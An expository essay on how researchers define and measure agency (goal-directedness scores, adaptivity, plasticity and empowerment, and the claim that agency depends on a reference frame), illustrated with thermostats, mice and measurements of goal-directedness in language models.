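*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the competition between two kinds of description with a score for one goal at a time. The score is the amount by which the goal predicts a system's choices better than random guessing does. Since the system may pursue the goal badly, the calculation considers every level of competence and uses the one that predicts best. For a single choice $d$ in a situation $s$, a model agent with competence $\beta$ chooses with probability

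$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the average reward that choice would bring. If $\beta$ is 0 the model chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the better option more and more reliably. With $n$ options, the score is

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

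averaged over what the system actually does.

To apply this to a thermostat, suppose the room is at 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half. When the thermostat sends "on", the temperature rises by 3 degrees before the next reading, and when it sends "off", the temperature falls by 3. A working thermostat sends "on" at 17°C and "off" at 23°C, so the room always reaches 20°C. A stuck thermostat always sends "on".

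Take the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees", with a reward of 1 for reaching 20°C and 0 otherwise. A fully competent model predicts every choice the working thermostat makes. The logarithm of a certain prediction is 0, and a coin toss gives $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so the score is

$$0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$$

which is the highest possible score for a choice between two options. The stuck thermostat makes the right choice for this goal only half the time. No level of competence predicts that better than a coin toss, so its score is 0.

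If the goal is "make it hot", the reward is the temperature the room reaches, and a competent model now always sends "on". That model predicts the stuck thermostat's behavior perfectly but the working one's only half the time, so the two thermostats' scores are swapped.

| | "Keep the room at 20 degrees" | "Make it hot" |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stuck thermostat | 0 | 0.69 |

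A thermostat that made the right choice 80% of the time for a goal of 20 degrees would score 0.19 on that goal. The most trivial of the goals that fit any behaviour, a reward of 0 for everything, scores 0 for every thermostat because it doesn't help predict what the thermostat will do.

If an observer may choose any goal that depends on the temperature reached, both thermostats score 0.69, so the score doesn't show that the stuck one is broken. A thermostat stuck on "off" also scores 0.69 if the goal is a cold room, as does one wired backwards if the goal is to avoid 20 degrees. In this room, every fixed rule gets the maximum score for some goal.

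Part of the problem is that a coin toss is a very weak baseline. "It wants the room hot" predicts the stuck thermostat far better than a coin toss does, but so does "it always sends 'on'", which mentions no goal. Dennett asked whether describing a system in terms of goals predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. Orseau and colleagues stay closer to that question by including a mechanical rule among the alternatives.

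The score also depends on how often the room is cold. If the room is at 17°C 90% of the time, the stuck thermostat takes the right action for a goal of 20°C 90% of the time, and its score rises from 0 to 0.37. If the room is always at 17°C, the two thermostats behave identically, and no measure based on that behaviour could tell them apart. Someone would have to warm the room to see a difference. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges this dependence, and suggests that interventions like those in the causal test might distinguish real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

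The backwards thermostat's score on "keep the room at 20 degrees" is also 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and a model of an agent that always chooses wrongly predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image again. A footnote in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a way to score such systems negatively, but this assumes that a system that reliably misses a goal isn't pursuing it badly.

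Easy goals also score lower than hard ones. In a gridworld with a cliff, researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal policy for each size. The score fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it by accident. The score is therefore best read as the strength of the evidence that the system pursues a goal, not as how much the system wants it.

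### How finely to state the goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The main difficulty it raises is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. The mouse would make the same run with any of these goals.

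Experiments can settle some of these questions. A thermostat's behaviour usually fits "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" equally well. But if someone puts a warm lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat lets the room go cold, which counts against the first version. An experimenter could also swap the mouse's cheese for a different piece to test whether the mouse was after that particular one. There is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an observer must decide where to stop. Some attributions are still better than others, because the lamp test gives the same result whoever is watching.

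Most measures also assume a single agent in a passive environment. If two mice are watching each other, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To work out what the other mouse should do, an observer has to model what each believes about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

### Measurements on language models

Researchers have recently measured goal-directedness in large language models, programs trained on text that can also choose actions step by step. Failure at a task is ambiguous here, because a model may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

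$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested how well it could measure by asking it only to estimate one block's height. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model with its measuring skill should average 17 cm, and its own towers average 16 cm. Its score is then 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17.

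In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. The test assumes that the goal is the one in the instructions, so it measures how fully a model pursues a goal somebody else gave it. It doesn't measure whether the goal is the model's own, which Barandiaran and colleagues would want to know.

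Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model as well. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square in a gridworld. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal, it picked up a useless key lying on one of them 67% of the time.

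Keys may be a minor goal for the model, or the goal square may be its only goal and it may have a habit of treating keys as useful. We can't tell which from its moves alone. Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where it and the goal were, along with some of its planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks wrong on the real grid may make sense given where the map places the model.

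The map alone is weak evidence of a goal, since a model avoiding the square would also need to keep track of it. The planned moves are better evidence because they show where the model is heading before it gets there.

Researchers still disagree about how much such internal evidence should matter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's purpose, with the lowest level for systems that have no representation of a goal and behave purely reactively. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, think that even an entirely reactive system, such as AlphaGo's network, can strongly invite the intentional stance.

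## Adaptivity: how it became a separate, fourth property

A thermostat stuck on "on" behaves as if its goal were a hot room, but it doesn't respond to the room's temperature. Someone who doesn't want to call it an agent can deny that it has a goal, or grant the goal and object that it never responds to anything. Abel and colleagues allowed for the second objection in 2025 by listing adaptivity as a separate property.

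Abel and colleagues describe their four-part account as due largely to Barandiaran and colleagues, and in one passage they attribute four conditions to the 2009 paper. That paper has three, and adaptivity isn't one of them. Abel and colleagues mention elsewhere that the earlier definition combines norms and adaptivity, but a reader could easily think the fourth condition dates from 2009.

In the 2009 paper, adaptation is part of regulation. A system can have a norm without responding to anything, as a kitten does when its mother warms it. Adaptation occurs only when the system itself acts to satisfy the norm, which requires asymmetry as well as normativity.

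Listing adaptivity separately makes it possible to describe a system that has a goal and produces its own behaviour but ignores its inputs. For example, a heater on a timer might come on at six every morning, in July as well as in January, so that the house is warm by seven. If a goal is any description that fits the system, the 2025 list lets us say that the heater has the goal of warming the house by seven but lacks adaptivity.

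The wording of the fourth property varies, however. Abel and colleagues require the system to steer its experience in light of its goals, but elsewhere they treat adaptivity as only whether, and how much, inputs influence outputs. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats warm rooms and lets cold ones get colder, meets the second version, but not the first if its goal is a comfortable room.

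### Responding, learning and staying alive

Researchers use "adaptive" in at least three senses. The least demanding is responsiveness, where the system's outputs vary with its inputs. Another is learning, where experience changes the policy itself, as Maes required. The third is self-preservation, where changes in behaviour help the system to survive. Barandiaran and colleagues use "adaptive" in roughly this third sense, and they take their account of the phases of an action from Di Paolo's 2005 paper, *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*.

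| System | Responsiveness | Learning | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | yes | no | no |
| Trained network with fixed weights | yes | no | no |
| Learning program | yes | yes, until learning stops | no |
| Bacterium climbing a food gradient | yes | unclear | yes |

A thermostat isn't adaptive if adaptivity requires self-preservation, because nothing it does keeps it in existence. Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis*, lecture notes adapted from a course of Di Paolo's, defines an adaptive system more loosely, as one that changes in response to disturbances so as to keep something constant, with survival only as an example. A thermostat meets this definition because it keeps the temperature of a room roughly constant.

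A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts them, and engineers often freeze them before using the network. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, treats learning as a search through a set of policies. The step size controls how much each new experience can change the weights. Once it falls permanently to zero, the search ends with the program settled on one policy.

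This is less clear for a network that keeps a record of earlier inputs. It can respond differently to the same input at different times, although its weights haven't changed. One could call that learning, or say that a single fixed policy takes the whole history into account. The notes from Monash University describe a very fine line between a change in a system's mechanism and its ordinary dynamics.

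The same question applies to a bacterium that stops climbing a sugar gradient when sugar no longer feeds it. Its policy has changed only if the policy is defined without the state of its metabolism. Either way, the change in behavior helps the bacterium survive, whereas a learning program's changes help it earn more reward, which it usually does not need in order to exist.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) compares a program that keeps learning with one that gradually stops. The simulated environment switched among ten small worlds, each with a different best policy. At every step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch, and the program received no signal telling it which world it was in. One version of the program kept its learning step size constant, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version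 that kept learning earned more reward. This result is unsurprising, as Abel and colleagues say, but the experiment separates two senses of "adaptive", since both versions responded to what they observed throughout but only the first was still learning at the end.

### Adaptive to what?

In a two-page note, *On the definition of adaptivity* (1963), the engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so people should ask what a system is adaptive to, rather than whether it is adaptive.

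This makes most sense if being adaptive means continuing to do acceptably well as conditions vary. An ordinary thermostat is then adaptive to changes in the weather, but not to having its heater swapped for a cooler. Even the stuck thermostat is adaptive to winter weather if the standard is only that the pipes don't freeze, because it meets that standard in every kind of winter. Zadeh's point implies that we can't say whether a system is adaptive until someone has specified the conditions and the standard. Whether the system meets that standard is then a question of fact.

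Abel and colleagues proved a related result about learning. They treat an agent as nothing more than a policy, which may involve chance. They then pick some set of policies, which they call a basis. A learning rule $\sigma$ looks at the history $h$ and selects one member of the basis to supply the next action. The basis generates an agent $\lambda$ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly:

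$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

Here $\sigma(h)$ is the member selected after history $h$, and the second $(h)$ applies that member to the same history. By their Theorem 3.1, for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that generate the agent without containing it. So every agent can be described as if it were searching through policies other than its own.

A working thermostat, for example, can be described using a basis of two policies, "always on" and "always off". The learning rule selects "always on" when the reading is cold and "always off" when it is warm. Described this way, the thermostat looks like a learner that changes its policy whenever the temperature changes.

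More surprisingly, the theorem also covers the stuck thermostat. Suppose one policy sends "on" at even-numbered steps and "off" at odd ones, and another does the opposite. If the learning rule always selects the policy that is about to send "on", the thermostat sends "on" at every step.

The theorem needs few assumptions. Time comes in separate steps, and the possible actions and observations each form a countable set (one whose members can be listed, even if the list never ends), with at least two actions. The basis can be any non-empty set of agents. The learning rule can be any fixed function from histories to members of the basis, however artificial or hard to compute, and it has to match the agent only on histories that could occur. The result depends mostly on this freedom to choose any learning rule, since no ordinary learning method would switch between two blinking policies just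 to keep a heater on.

Abel and colleagues call an agent a continual learner, relative to a basis, if the basis generates the agent and the agent never settles permanently on one member of it. By this definition the stuck thermostat is a continual learner relative to the two blinking policies, but not relative to a basis that contains "always on", because it follows that policy from the start.

They give two reasons for thinking that this doesn't make their definition empty. They conjecture that any definition using words like "learning" and "convergence" will need some arbitrary reference point. They also argue that the choice is far from arbitrary in practice. An engineer who builds a neural network has already chosen the basis, which is every possible setting of the weights, and a learning rule that can run on the available computers. This is a good reply for engineered systems, but it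 helps less with a bacterium, since nobody has specified which parts of its chemistry correspond to the weights.

In 2025, Abel and colleagues cited the theorem as support for their claim that whether a system is adaptive depends on a prior choice. The theorem supports the claim about learning, since the choice of basis determines whether a policy has changed, but it gives much weaker support for the claim about responsiveness. The stuck thermostat's imagined switches between blinking policies follow the clock, not the temperature, so describing it as a learner doesn't make its output depend on its input. Once someone has specified the inputs, the outputs and the conditions for comparing them, one can measure how much the outputs depend on the inputs.

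### Plasticity and empowerment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues propose such a measure in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). Plasticity is the amount of information that flows from a system's observations to its actions. They build it from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has 0.

For one observation $O$ followed by one action $A$, the information is the reduction in uncertainty about the action that comes from knowing the observation:

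$$I(O;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid O)$$

Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm. Someone who hasn't seen the reading can't tell whether a working thermostat will send "on" or "off", so $H(A)$ is 1 bit. Someone who has seen it knows which signal the thermostat will send, so $H(A \mid O)$ is 0 and the information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A stuck thermostat always sends "on", so there is no uncertainty for the reading to remove, and the information is 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

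| Thermostat | Information from reading to signal |
|---|---|
| Working | 1 bit |
| Wired backwards | 1 bit |
| Follows its reading 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Stuck on "on" | 0 bits |

The backwards thermostat scores as well as the working one because the measure doesn't account for goals. The score also depends on where we draw the thermostat's boundary. If the unreliable thermostat's sensor is right only 90% of the time and we count the state of the room as the observation, instead of the sensor reading, the information falls to 0.32 bits.

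Over $n$ steps, with each observation coming just before the corresponding action, the quantity is a sum:

$$I(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the information that the observations so far give about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions gave. Plasticity is the largest value of this sum across the set of environments the investigator chooses. It is above zero if and only if, at some step in at least one of these environments, knowing the observations makes the action easier to predict. A system has zero plasticity if its actions depend only on how much time has passed, like the heater on a timer, or only on its own previous actions, like a light that blinks on and off. Abel and colleagues extend the measure to compare observations from one period with actions from another.

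They also give a version for learning, which replaces the actions with the policies the system is using. A working thermostat then scores 0 bits if we say it follows one rule throughout, but 1 bit per reading if we say it alternates between "always on" and "always off". The measure therefore still depends on the choice of basis.

Empowerment is the information that flows the other way, from actions to later observations. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much control a system has over what it observes. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, since its driver can bring about more outcomes.

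In this framework, an agent and its environment are both functions that take the history so far and produce the next symbol. Only the names of the symbols differ. A system's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so his plasticity equals her empowerment.

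A system can't have as much as possible of both over the same period. The information that its observations and actions share is the sum of the two flows, and this total can't exceed what either sequence is able to carry. For a period with $k$ observations and $l$ actions, this gives

$$\text{plasticity} + \text{empowerment} \le \min(k \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|,\; l \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|)$$

where $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions. With one temperature reading and one signal, each with two possibilities, the limit is 1 bit. A thermostat whose signal follows the reading exactly has used all of it.

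Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each of which has a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light, so the mouse learns something new at every step. In the room at the far right, the lever controls the light completely, but the mouse can't learn anything about the random process. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control and can learn something about the process. The limit applies only when both flows are measured over the same periods, so the mouse can still learn in the left room and then control the light in the right one.

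They end by speculating that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, a claim they leave to later work. This criterion omits goals, which makes the symmetry between agent and environment a problem. The thermostat's plasticity is the room's empowerment, and its empowerment is the room's plasticity, so if both are above zero for the thermostat, they are for the room too. That is the right result in poker, where both players are agents, but here it would make the room an agent as well.

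Perfectly predictable systems pose another problem for this measure of plasticity. Suppose that "on" always makes the next reading warm and "off" always makes it cold. A working thermostat will then alternate between the two, and anyone who knows its earlier signals can predict the next one without looking at a reading. Its plasticity in that room is therefore zero, even though it is responding correctly. Abel and colleagues accept this result because, they argue, a deterministic environment could not have unfolded in any other way. One remedy is to include other environments in the comparison, such as a room whose temperature varies at random.

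The same reasoning applies to empowerment. If a thermostat follows its readings without error, the readings determine its signals, so the signals add no information about what happens next. Its empowerment is therefore zero when calculated only from what this thermostat does. The usual definition avoids this by taking the maximum over a set of agents that could be in the same position. But that measures the control available from the position, and a stuck thermostat there would have just as much.

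### Whether adaptivity excludes anything new

If adaptivity is a separate requirement, there should be something that has a boundary, goals and its own source of action but fails to be an agent only because it isn't adaptive. The heater on a timer is a poor candidate because, by Dennett's standard, it has no goal. "It wants the house warm by seven" predicts no more than "it comes on at six".

A critic could argue that no candidate will do better. Abel and colleagues require goals that regulate how the system interacts with its environment, and it is hard to see how a goal could do that in a system that receives no information about how things are going. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow included feedback in their definition of purpose. Barandiaran and colleagues included adaptation in regulation, and the causal test in *Discovering Agents* makes it part of being the source of an action. On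 any of these accounts, a system with the first three properties already responds to its inputs, at least over some period, so the fourth is redundant.

Someone who wants to keep the fourth property needs a better example than the heater, such as a hypothetical machine that solves a hundred scrambled Rubik's cubes, one after another, by carrying out a stored list of 2,000 turns. It has no camera or sense of touch. Its own motors and memory produce the turns, so it plausibly counts as the source of its action if modulation is enough. "It is solving the cubes" is also a much shorter description than the list and predicts the turns far better than guessing, so the machine has a goal by Dennett's standard. But if someone twists one face of a cube halfway through, the machine carries on and leaves that cube scrambled. Most people would hesitate to call it an agent, and the obvious reason is that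 it can't respond to what happens.

The critic can ask where the list came from. If a programmer worked it out, solving the cubes was the programmer's goal, so a definition that requires a system to have its own goals excludes the machine without an adaptivity condition. If the machine examined the cubes with a camera and then switched the camera off, its turns depend on earlier inputs. Its plasticity is above zero when measured from the period of looking to the period of turning, but zero within the period of turning. It therefore passes a test of responsiveness that covers both periods, so it isn't an example of a system that lacks adaptivity.

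So the example works only for a machine that follows somebody else's plan, and only against a definition that says a system has a goal if it is useful to describe it as having one. Dennett held this view, and anyone who shares it has good reason to require responsiveness as well, since nothing else on the list would exclude the machine. Definitions that require feedback, or a norm that arises from self-maintenance, already exclude it.

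The other senses of "adaptive" don't make a better fourth property. Requiring self-preservation would bring back the 2009 definition, which already combines adaptation with self-maintenance. Requiring learning would exclude more systems, including every thermostat and every trained network with fixed weights, however well they pursue their goals. It would also exclude a bacterium that finds food by a fixed rule, which is a serious drawback if the definition is supposed to cover the simplest living agents. Some later definitions drop adaptivity and require persistence over time instead.

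## The 2025 argument that all four properties depend on prior choices

Testing for any of the four properties requires first deciding where the system ends, which causal variables to study, what counts as a goal, or what counts as adapting. Abel and colleagues concluded from this in 2025 that agency is "frame-dependent", meaning that whether a system is an agent always depends on a set of prior choices.

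1. A system is an agent if and only if it has all four properties.
2. Judging whether a system has any one of them requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.
3. So judging whether a system is an agent requires all of those choices.

They support the second step with Jiang's work on boundaries, the role of causal variables in *Discovering Agents*, the fact that many reward functions fit any behaviour, and Zadeh's remark about adaptivity together with Theorem 3.1.

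They call the whole set of choices a reference frame. It has four parts:

- a boundary between what is inside the system and what is outside;
- a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system causes its own action;
- a principle for telling whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal;
- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The boundary differs slightly from the other three choices because it determines which system they apply to. Abel and colleagues accept that someone might see it as a different kind of choice, but say their conclusion doesn't depend on the boundary alone.

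In physics, an object's speed depends on the reference frame in which it is measured. A passenger sitting in a train moves at 0 km/h relative to the carriage and 100 km/h relative to the track, and neither speed is more correct than the other.

### One thermostat in two frames

The same working thermostat is an agent in the lenient frame below but not in the strict one.

| Part of the frame | Lenient frame | Strict frame |
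|---|---|---|
| Boundary | the plastic case on the wall | the case, the wiring and the heater |
| Causal variables | the heater's setting is a condition that the thermostat alters, so it is the source of its action | the position of the metal strip is a condition that the air alters, so it is not the source |
| Principle for goals | a goal must predict the signals better than a coin toss, so it has one | a goal must predict them better than a rule that mentions no goal, so it has none |
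| What counts as adapting | any change of output that follows a change of input, so it adapts | only a change in the rule itself, so it doesn't |
| Agent? | yes | no |

Both frames use the 2009 test for the source of action, which is based on which side alters the conditions of the interaction. The goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts the signals better than a coin toss but no better than the rule "on when cold, off when warm", so in the strict frame the goal adds no predictive power.

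Every choice in either column is defensible. People using the two frames would also agree about every reading, signal and wire in the thermostat, so measuring it further would not settle their disagreement.

Two people can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent without differing on all four choices. If the boundary stays at the plastic case, the other three choices can be combined in eight ways, and the thermostat is an agent in only one of them. Requiring a change of rule, for instance, excludes it even if the other choices are lenient.

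### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders had tied agency to an observer's choices two decades earlier. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated range of values and a statement of what it represents. For example, one level might describe a traffic light as red, amber or green, while a more detailed one gives the wavelength of its light.

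They call a system an agent if it is interactive (it can respond to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). "Autonomous" is a much weaker requirement here than in the 2009 definition, since the system doesn't have to sustain itself. Each criterion makes sense only at a stated level. A stone watched for ten seconds with the naked eye from ten metres away isn't interactive, but over a long period it erodes.

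The argument's most useful example is a program that learns. A user who sees only what it does will find that its rules change, and so consider it adaptable, while someone who reads the code will find that it follows the same rules throughout, and so consider it not adaptable. Donald Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine of 1961 illustrates this. It had about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, filled with coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move, added beads of the same colours after a win, and removed beads after a loss. An opponent would notice the machine changing how it played, but if the beads count as part of the machine's state, the procedure never changes.

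These criteria only partly match the four properties. Autonomy resembles the source of action, while interactivity and adaptability correspond to responding and learning. Goals don't appear, which suits the theory's purpose. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the same two authors argue that there is room for moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, including software. But the choice of level doesn't always favour the machine. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents.

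A level of abstraction has an exact definition, which a reference frame lacks, but a system can still count as an agent only because the observer has left out a relevant variable. Suppose an observer records a thermostat's temperature readings and its signals to the heater, but not the setting of its dial, which the householder sometimes turns. The signals follow the readings, so the thermostat is interactive. The heater sometimes comes on although the reading hasn't changed, so the thermostat is autonomous. The temperature at which it switches also shifts from week to week, so it is adaptable. It is therefore an agent at this level. If the observer adds the dial to the observables, every change has a stimulus and a single fixed rule connects the dial, the reading and the signal, so the thermostat is no longer autonomous or adaptable.

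### Gaps in the inference

Abel and colleagues make claims of different strengths about the four properties. They say that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that goals depend on a reference point for nearly all systems. Their other two claims are weaker. They say that there are cases where the choice of causal variables determines whether an agent appears, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. Their conclusion is about every system, which doesn't follow from claims about "cases" and "many".

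Even if the verdict on each property changes with the frame, the verdict on whether a system has all of them, and so is an agent, may not. For example, a thermostat whose dial nobody touches can be judged by the criteria of Floridi and Sanders. At a level that includes readings and signals, it is interactive but not autonomous, because its signal never changes unprompted. If the level includes only the signals, no stimulus is in view, so the thermostat is autonomous but not interactive. It isn't an agent at either level, because the criteria require both properties.

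The argument doesn't require all four properties to depend on prior choices. If a system clearly has three of them, a disputed choice about the fourth is enough to put its agency in dispute. Abel and colleagues could therefore drop their claim about causal variables, for which the evidence is weakest, and still be right about the thermostat. But if a stone lacks even one property in every reasonable frame, no choice about the others can make it an agent.

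They could reply that judging whether a stone is an agent still requires a frame, even if every frame gives the same answer. Similarly, all observers moving at a steady speed find the same speed of light in a vacuum, though each has to measure it in some frame. This weaker claim is plausible, but it would allow the agency of stones, and perhaps of people, to be as objective as the speed of light, and the term "frame-dependent" suggests otherwise.

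The stronger claim can be written out. Let a frame be $f = (b, v, g, c)$, where $b$ is the boundary, $v$ the causal variables, $g$ the principle for goals and $c$ the changes that count as adapting. If $s_b$ is the system that the boundary picks out, then

$$\text{Agent}(s, f) = \text{Source}(s_b, v) \land \text{Goal}(s_b, g) \land \text{Adaptive}(s_b, c)$$

where $\land$ means "and". The claim is that for every system $s$ there are two reasonable frames that give different answers. Everything then depends on which frames are reasonable. If $g$ can be any principle at all, including "nothing has goals", then even a person isn't an agent in some frames, and the claim is trivial for anything that is an agent in others. If only one frame is reasonable, the claim is false.

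Abel and colleagues give no rule for deciding this. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work, though they suspect that the building blocks already exist. No later definition of the four-part frame has turned up.

Some parts of the frame may also be needed only because the definitions are unfinished. Two physicists who agree on what "speed" means will still get different speeds for the passenger if one measures from the carriage and the other from the track. By contrast, people who disagree about whether the thermostat adapts might stop disagreeing once they agreed on what "adapts" means. Abel and colleagues expect agency to depend on a frame however it is defined, and Theorem 3.1 gives them some support in the case of learning. It implies that even if everyone agrees that only a change of policy counts as learning,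 someone still has to choose a basis. For goals, it depends on whether people would still have a choice to make after agreeing on a principle.

### Better and worse frames

A judgement can depend on a choice that isn't arbitrary. For example, legislatures choose the age at which someone legally becomes an adult. Choosing 18 instead of 17 or 19 is largely arbitrary, but 4 would be a mistake, because the limit is supposed to mark when people can manage their own affairs. Levels of abstraction can also be better or worse for a purpose. Someone ordering wine needs to know its price and supplier, which are irrelevant to someone tasting it.

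Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices in a frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that a choice is necessary and that more than one option is plausible. They also ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, which would have little point if all frames were equally good. One principle they suggest, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is to compare frames by how well they predict or explain.

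This standard does rank some frames, since leaving the dial out of the description makes the thermostat's signals harder to predict. It can also help to decide between the lenient and strict principles for goals. When an electrician has rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat keeps sending "on", as the mechanical rule predicts, whereas something competently pursuing 20 degrees would stop. A person operating that heater by hand would probably switch it off, which a short rule that mentions no goal would be unlikely to predict.

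Predictive power seems to exclude the thermostat and include the person only when we consider the rewired heater. In an ordinary room, the goal and the mechanical rule predict the thermostat's behavior equally well, so someone has to choose which situations the predictions should cover.

Orseau and colleagues describe an idealised calculation that depends much less on what the observer believed at the start. It considers every computer program that could describe the system as a device, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. Let $d$ be the probability that one of these programs gives to everything the system has done so far, and let $M_d$ be the probability given by all of them together. Then

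$$\log_2 \frac{1}{M_d} - \log_2 \frac{1}{d} \le \ell$$

The left side measures, in bits, how much worse the combined prediction has done than that program's. If a program of 100 bits describes the system correctly, this difference never exceeds 100 bits in total. Over 10,000 steps, that is an average of at most 0.01 bits per step. The starting weights therefore matter less as evidence accumulates.

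The choice between "agent" and "device" is harder to make independent of prior assumptions. A program that works out the best actions for any goal is itself a device. If that program takes $k$ bits, any agent can be described as a device using at most $k$ extra bits. So with equal starting odds, no amount of evidence can raise the odds of "agent" above $2^k$ to 1. In most programming languages $k$ would be large, so the limit would hardly matter. In a language with a built-in command for planning, $k$ might be 3, which would limit the odds to 8 to 1 however long anyone watched.

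Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run, which greatly weakens this limit. But planning time is then counted for the devices and not for the agent descriptions, so everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose smaller starting weights for goals, such as $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, but somebody has to choose how much smaller. The calculation also assumes that the system and its inputs and outputs have already been identified, so it can't help with the boundary. Predictive power can therefore rule out some frames, but more than one remains.

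### A frame that the agent supplies

The strongest opposition comes from the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a living system separates itself from its surroundings and can fail by its own standards, with or without an observer. They call mutual dependence "an objective criterion" for telling a system apart. By that test, the sugar outside a bacterium isn't part of it, because the bacterium's metabolism depends on the sugar but the sugar doesn't depend on the bacterium.

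A biologist could check whether a cell's processes depend on one another by stopping one at a time and recording which others stop. A colleague who drew the boundary halfway through the cell would get the same results, and they would show that processes on each side of that line fail without those on the other. The norm doesn't depend on the colleague's choice either, because a burst membrane destroys the cell whatever anyone counts as a goal.

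For Barandiaran and colleagues, agency also involves a reference frame, but the agent supplies it. They want researchers to work out what a bacterium's surroundings are like from its own frame of reference, although an observer could describe them from any convenient point.

Abel and colleagues could reply that using self-maintenance as the test for goals is itself a choice, but that isn't enough. People also choose what "alive" means, and choosing a different meaning doesn't change the state of a bacterium.

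A better answer is that the test leaves choices open even for someone who accepts it. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether features of the environment that keep depending on an agent should count as part of it. A beaver's dam, for example, keeps the water around the lodge deep enough to protect the lodge, and the dam decays unless the beaver repairs it. By the mutual-dependence test, the dam therefore seems to be part of the beaver. To exclude the dam, someone has to choose how quickly, or how completely, one must fail without the other. Barandiaran and colleagues also admit that the modeller often decides what counts as modulation.

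A related dispute is about whether to study behaviour or mechanisms. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, report that in 2016 McGregor called the 2009 definition hard to formalise and proposed interpreting systems from outside with the intentional stance. They reply that predicting what a system does isn't the same as finding the mechanism responsible. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that inferring agency only from behaviour is circular, because it makes behaviour the mark of agency even though behaviour can mislead about what is happening inside.

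Ohmura and colleagues propose a mechanism in which a system's goals change according to their own laws, and feedback then brings the system's physical state into line with them. Whether a system works this way would be a fact about the system, but they take the distinction between system and environment as given. They also list four levels of agency (pursuing goals, switching between them, generating them, and determining one's own acts) and accept that researchers may disagree about which level qualifies a system as an agent. So even an account based on mechanisms requires someone to choose the system's boundary and the level of agency required.

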